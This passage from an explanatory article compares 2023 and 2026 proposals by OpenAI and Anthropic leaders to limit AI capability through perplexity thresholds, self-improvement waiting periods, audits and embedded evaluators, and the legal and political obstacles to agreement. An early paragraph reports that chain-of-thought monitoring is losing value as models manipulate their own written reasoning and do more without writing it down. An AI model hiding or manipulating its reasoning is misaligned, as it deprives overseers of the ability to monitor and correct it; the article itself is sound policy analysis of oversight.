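| Below 0.80 | Below 2.23 | Over 45% | Advanced work in cybersecurity and mathematics |
| 0.76 | 2.14 | 47% | Solve open problems in mathematics |
| 0.68 to 0.70 | 1.97 to 2.01 | 50 to 51% | Unknown |

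Pachocki proposed that developers agree not to cross a certain level, based on perplexity and other measurements, until they could understand and monitor their models well enough. They would then move on to a further limit. He didn't say what the first limit should be or when it should apply. One possible condition for moving on is a successor to chain-of-thought monitoring, in which overseers read the reasoning a model writes down as it works. He had explained in September that chain-of-thought monitoring was losing its value because models increasingly mix their reasoning with messages that the company has to supervise, are getting better at manipulating their own reasoning, and can do more without writing it down.

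A limit on perplexity, like any limit on capability, would cover gains from better algorithms as well as from more chips. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Mowshowitz quotes a METR employee who, speaking for himself, called perplexity "directionally much better than just compute" for this reason. The employee thought much of the recent acceleration in AI research came from using compute more efficiently.

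Pachocki acknowledged weaknesses in his measure, starting with the difficulty of comparing laboratories. Developers use different test data and divide text into tokens differently. Suppose 1,000 bytes of code make 250 tokens for one developer and 200 for another, and the whole sample is equally hard for both models to predict. If the first model scores 0.80 per token, the second scores 1.00, because the same total is spread over fewer tokens. A developer could therefore comply with a limit just by changing how it divides text.

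Microsoft's head of AI, Mustafa Suleyman, suggested dividing by bytes instead of tokens, which would remove this problem. Microsoft reported a score of 0.819 for its own base model, close to that of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The scores were comparable only because Microsoft used the same tokens as OpenAI and had permission to use its test data. Most rivals use different tokens and don't have that permission. A rival whose training data contained less code might also score badly on OpenAI's sample without being less capable in general.

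Perplexity also doesn't capture most of what happens after pre-training. Pachocki acknowledges that chain-of-thought reasoning makes models far more capable without improving their perplexity score. Mowshowitz notes that OpenAI's graph shows little difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came almost three years later. A limit slightly beyond GPT-4's level would therefore have let OpenAI develop nearly all its reasoning models up to GPT-5.2. Developers that reached a perplexity limit could keep improving their models by putting compute into reinforcement learning, which is why OpenAI wants other evaluations alongside perplexity.

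Pachocki stresses that it was not clear beforehand which abilities would appear at which score, and he doesn't know what will appear between 0.68 and 0.70. Any particular limit is therefore a guess. Lower perplexity also may not have caused the jump in mathematics, since almost everything about AI models was improving at the same time.

The last difficulty is that even the best model can't predict some text, so the score can never reach zero, and nobody knows how low it can go. If the lowest possible score is 0.60, going from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 removed about a fifth of the avoidable error, or 0.08 out of 0.39. Going from 0.70 to 0.68 would also remove a fifth, although the score would change only a quarter as much. Near the minimum, a small mistake in setting the limit could therefore allow a large gain in intelligence.

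### Two proposals on one day

On 30 November, Altman and Brockman made the idea company policy in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. They called for "evolving limits on how smart superintelligence becomes relative to people". They argued that people might be unable to control even a perfectly aligned AI if it were far beyond their understanding. The limits could rise as safety methods improved and people became more capable. They also wanted developers to show that they had sufficient safeguards before passing each of a series of capability thresholds. They thought the test for the first threshold should be whether people can monitor the model.

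In a post reproduced by NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026), Altman admitted that this was "not a natural position for me to be excited about". He called it a high-level idea whose details would matter a lot. One missing detail is how to compare a model with people. He and Brockman describe perplexity as their "closest approximation of model IQ". Unlike an IQ score, which ranks a person against other people, perplexity measures a model against a sample of text, so it does not show where human intelligence lies or what twice as much would be. They also named no regulator and did not mention compute.

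In a second essay published a few hours earlier, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pre-training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, and asked Congress for a law with five elements. Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) lists them as compulsory risk assessments, outside testing and audits, embedded evaluators, a waiting period for self-improvement, and powers to block models that reach a capability threshold without matching safety standards.

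The waiting period is the closest of these to a speed limit. A developer that built a much more capable model would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using it to improve the next generation, and the regulator could extend the wait. A 90-day wait would allow at most about four such rounds of improvement a year, however many chips the developer had. This would directly affect takeoff speed, which was Altman's concern in 2023. But the wait would apply only to large improvements, so a developer might avoid it by making many small ones. Anthropic was trying a 14-day version on itself, which would allow up to 26 rounds a year.

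Amodei did not propose a ceiling on American developers' compute either. He wants to restrict China's compute through export controls on advanced chips and the equipment to make them.

### What each proposal would limit

| Proposal | What it would limit | Who would enforce it | How they would measure it | Limits compute? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Altman, February 2023 | Growth of compute for creating new models | Leading developers, by agreement | Not stated | Yes |
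| OpenAI's founders, May 2023 | Yearly growth in capability | Developers, backed by an international body | No unit given; tracking compute and energy would help | No |
| Pachocki, September 2026 | Scaling by developers that do not meet safety bars | Auditors, governments or international bodies | Progress in alignment and monitoring | Not directly |
| Inspectorate described by Altman, October 2026 | Release of the most powerful systems | International body | Audits, with monitoring of compute | No |
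| Pachocki, 22 November 2026 | Capability, until monitoring improves | Developers, by commitment | Perplexity and other measurements | No |
| Altman and Brockman, 30 November 2026 | Capability relative to people | Not stated | Perplexity and other evaluations | No |
| Amodei, 30 November 2026 | Speed of self-improvement; capability without matching safety | American regulators | Days of waiting; tests and audits | No |

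Only the first row has a definite limit on compute. Within three months in 2023, OpenAI moved from discussing limits on compute to discussing limits on capability. This was long before it ordered most of its hardware, so the expansion probably doesn't fully explain the change. The comparison with people and the attempt to find a unit of measurement are new in 2026.

### A late return or a replacement

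A sympathetic reader could treat the November proposals as the agreement Altman had in mind in 2023. They come late in AI development, they would bind the leading developers together, and OpenAI published competitively sensitive data to start the discussion. Altman hoped the field could "agree to common limits". The change of measure is defensible, because GPT-5 showed how much a developer can gain without a larger training run.

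A limit on perplexity would also restrain some uses of compute. If more compute lowers perplexity, a developer that has reached the limit has less reason to pay for a larger pre-training run. Pachocki attributes the steep improvement in OpenAI's scores during 2026 mostly to long-term research and compute investments, and less to automation.

Under a perplexity limit, OpenAI could still use the chips to serve more customers, run more research agents or do more reinforcement learning, so it would not have to cancel any data centres. OpenAI and TensorWave announced their deal for 457 megawatts six days before Pachocki's essay appeared. The proposal also requires little of OpenAI for now, because it contains no number and OpenAI can keep improving its models until the industry agrees on one.

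This kind of limit could also create a compute overhang, which opponents of a pause warn about, because it holds capability still while hardware keeps growing. Two years at a perplexity limit could lead to the same 16-fold jump in affordable compute as the two-year freeze described earlier. Pachocki also thinks it conceivable that AI systems will find many major improvements in pre-training in quick succession as soon as 2027, in which case developers could have better algorithms to use as well once the limit rose. They would then need to raise it in small steps, and OpenAI has not explained how large the steps should be.

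The proposals are therefore best seen as a return to the founders' May 2023 idea, with a better measure, and as a replacement for Altman's February idea. OpenAI has sought a shared limit seriously enough to give up some secrecy and some weeks of training, but it has not publicly sought the limit that would have slowed its own compute purchases.

### Obstacles to an agreement

Competition law may partly explain this. American law restricts agreements between competitors, and Amodei thinks AI companies would need a government waiver to coordinate their pace, according to Infobae's *El CEO de Anthropic escribió lo mismo que el investigador que renunció* (2026). An agreement among some of the largest users of AI chips to buy fewer of them could look more like a cartel than an agreement on a common safety test would. Congress was considering a bill to give AI companies clearer protection when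 they cooperate on safety.

The governments that would have to permit or enforce a limit were mostly hostile. President Trump rejected a slowdown in September on the grounds that "whoever wins AI wins", as Alberto quotes him in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*. The Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, called Amodei's plan an attempt to hold back China's AI and preserve American dominance. This suspicion is easy to understand, since Amodei supports chip controls and is asking China to accept limits from countries that are trying to restrict its hardware.

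Some large companies are also opposed. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of Nvidia objected to the standards body that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic were setting up, because they thought it would protect the leading developers from competition. Nvidia has an even stronger commercial reason to oppose a limit on compute, because it sells the chips that a limit would affect.

A developer that slows down alone can quickly lose its position. According to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, Amodei called six weeks a substantial delay because only a few months usually separate the leading American developers and their lead over China is rarely more than a year. Anthropic had gone public 11 days before the essay and OpenAI was preparing to, so both also had investors to consider. Mowshowitz thought securities law might prevent Anthropic from publishing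 its perplexity scores before mid-December, because investors could ask why it had left them out of its prospectus.

Any agreement would also need a way to detect violations. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* points out that nobody outside Anthropic had seen the original November date for its training run or would see the new run begin, and that the company decides for itself when its safety work is good enough. OpenAI also complained about this lack of visibility, since it was making costly safety decisions without knowing whether its rivals were doing the same.

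Embedded evaluators are the proposed remedy, and a perplexity limit would depend heavily on them because the score exists only on a developer's own computers. Mowshowitz writes in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that the laboratories have not given evaluators everything an employee can see, partly to protect their intellectual property. Large data centres are much harder to hide, so outsiders could check a limit on a developer's total compute more easily than a perplexity limit.
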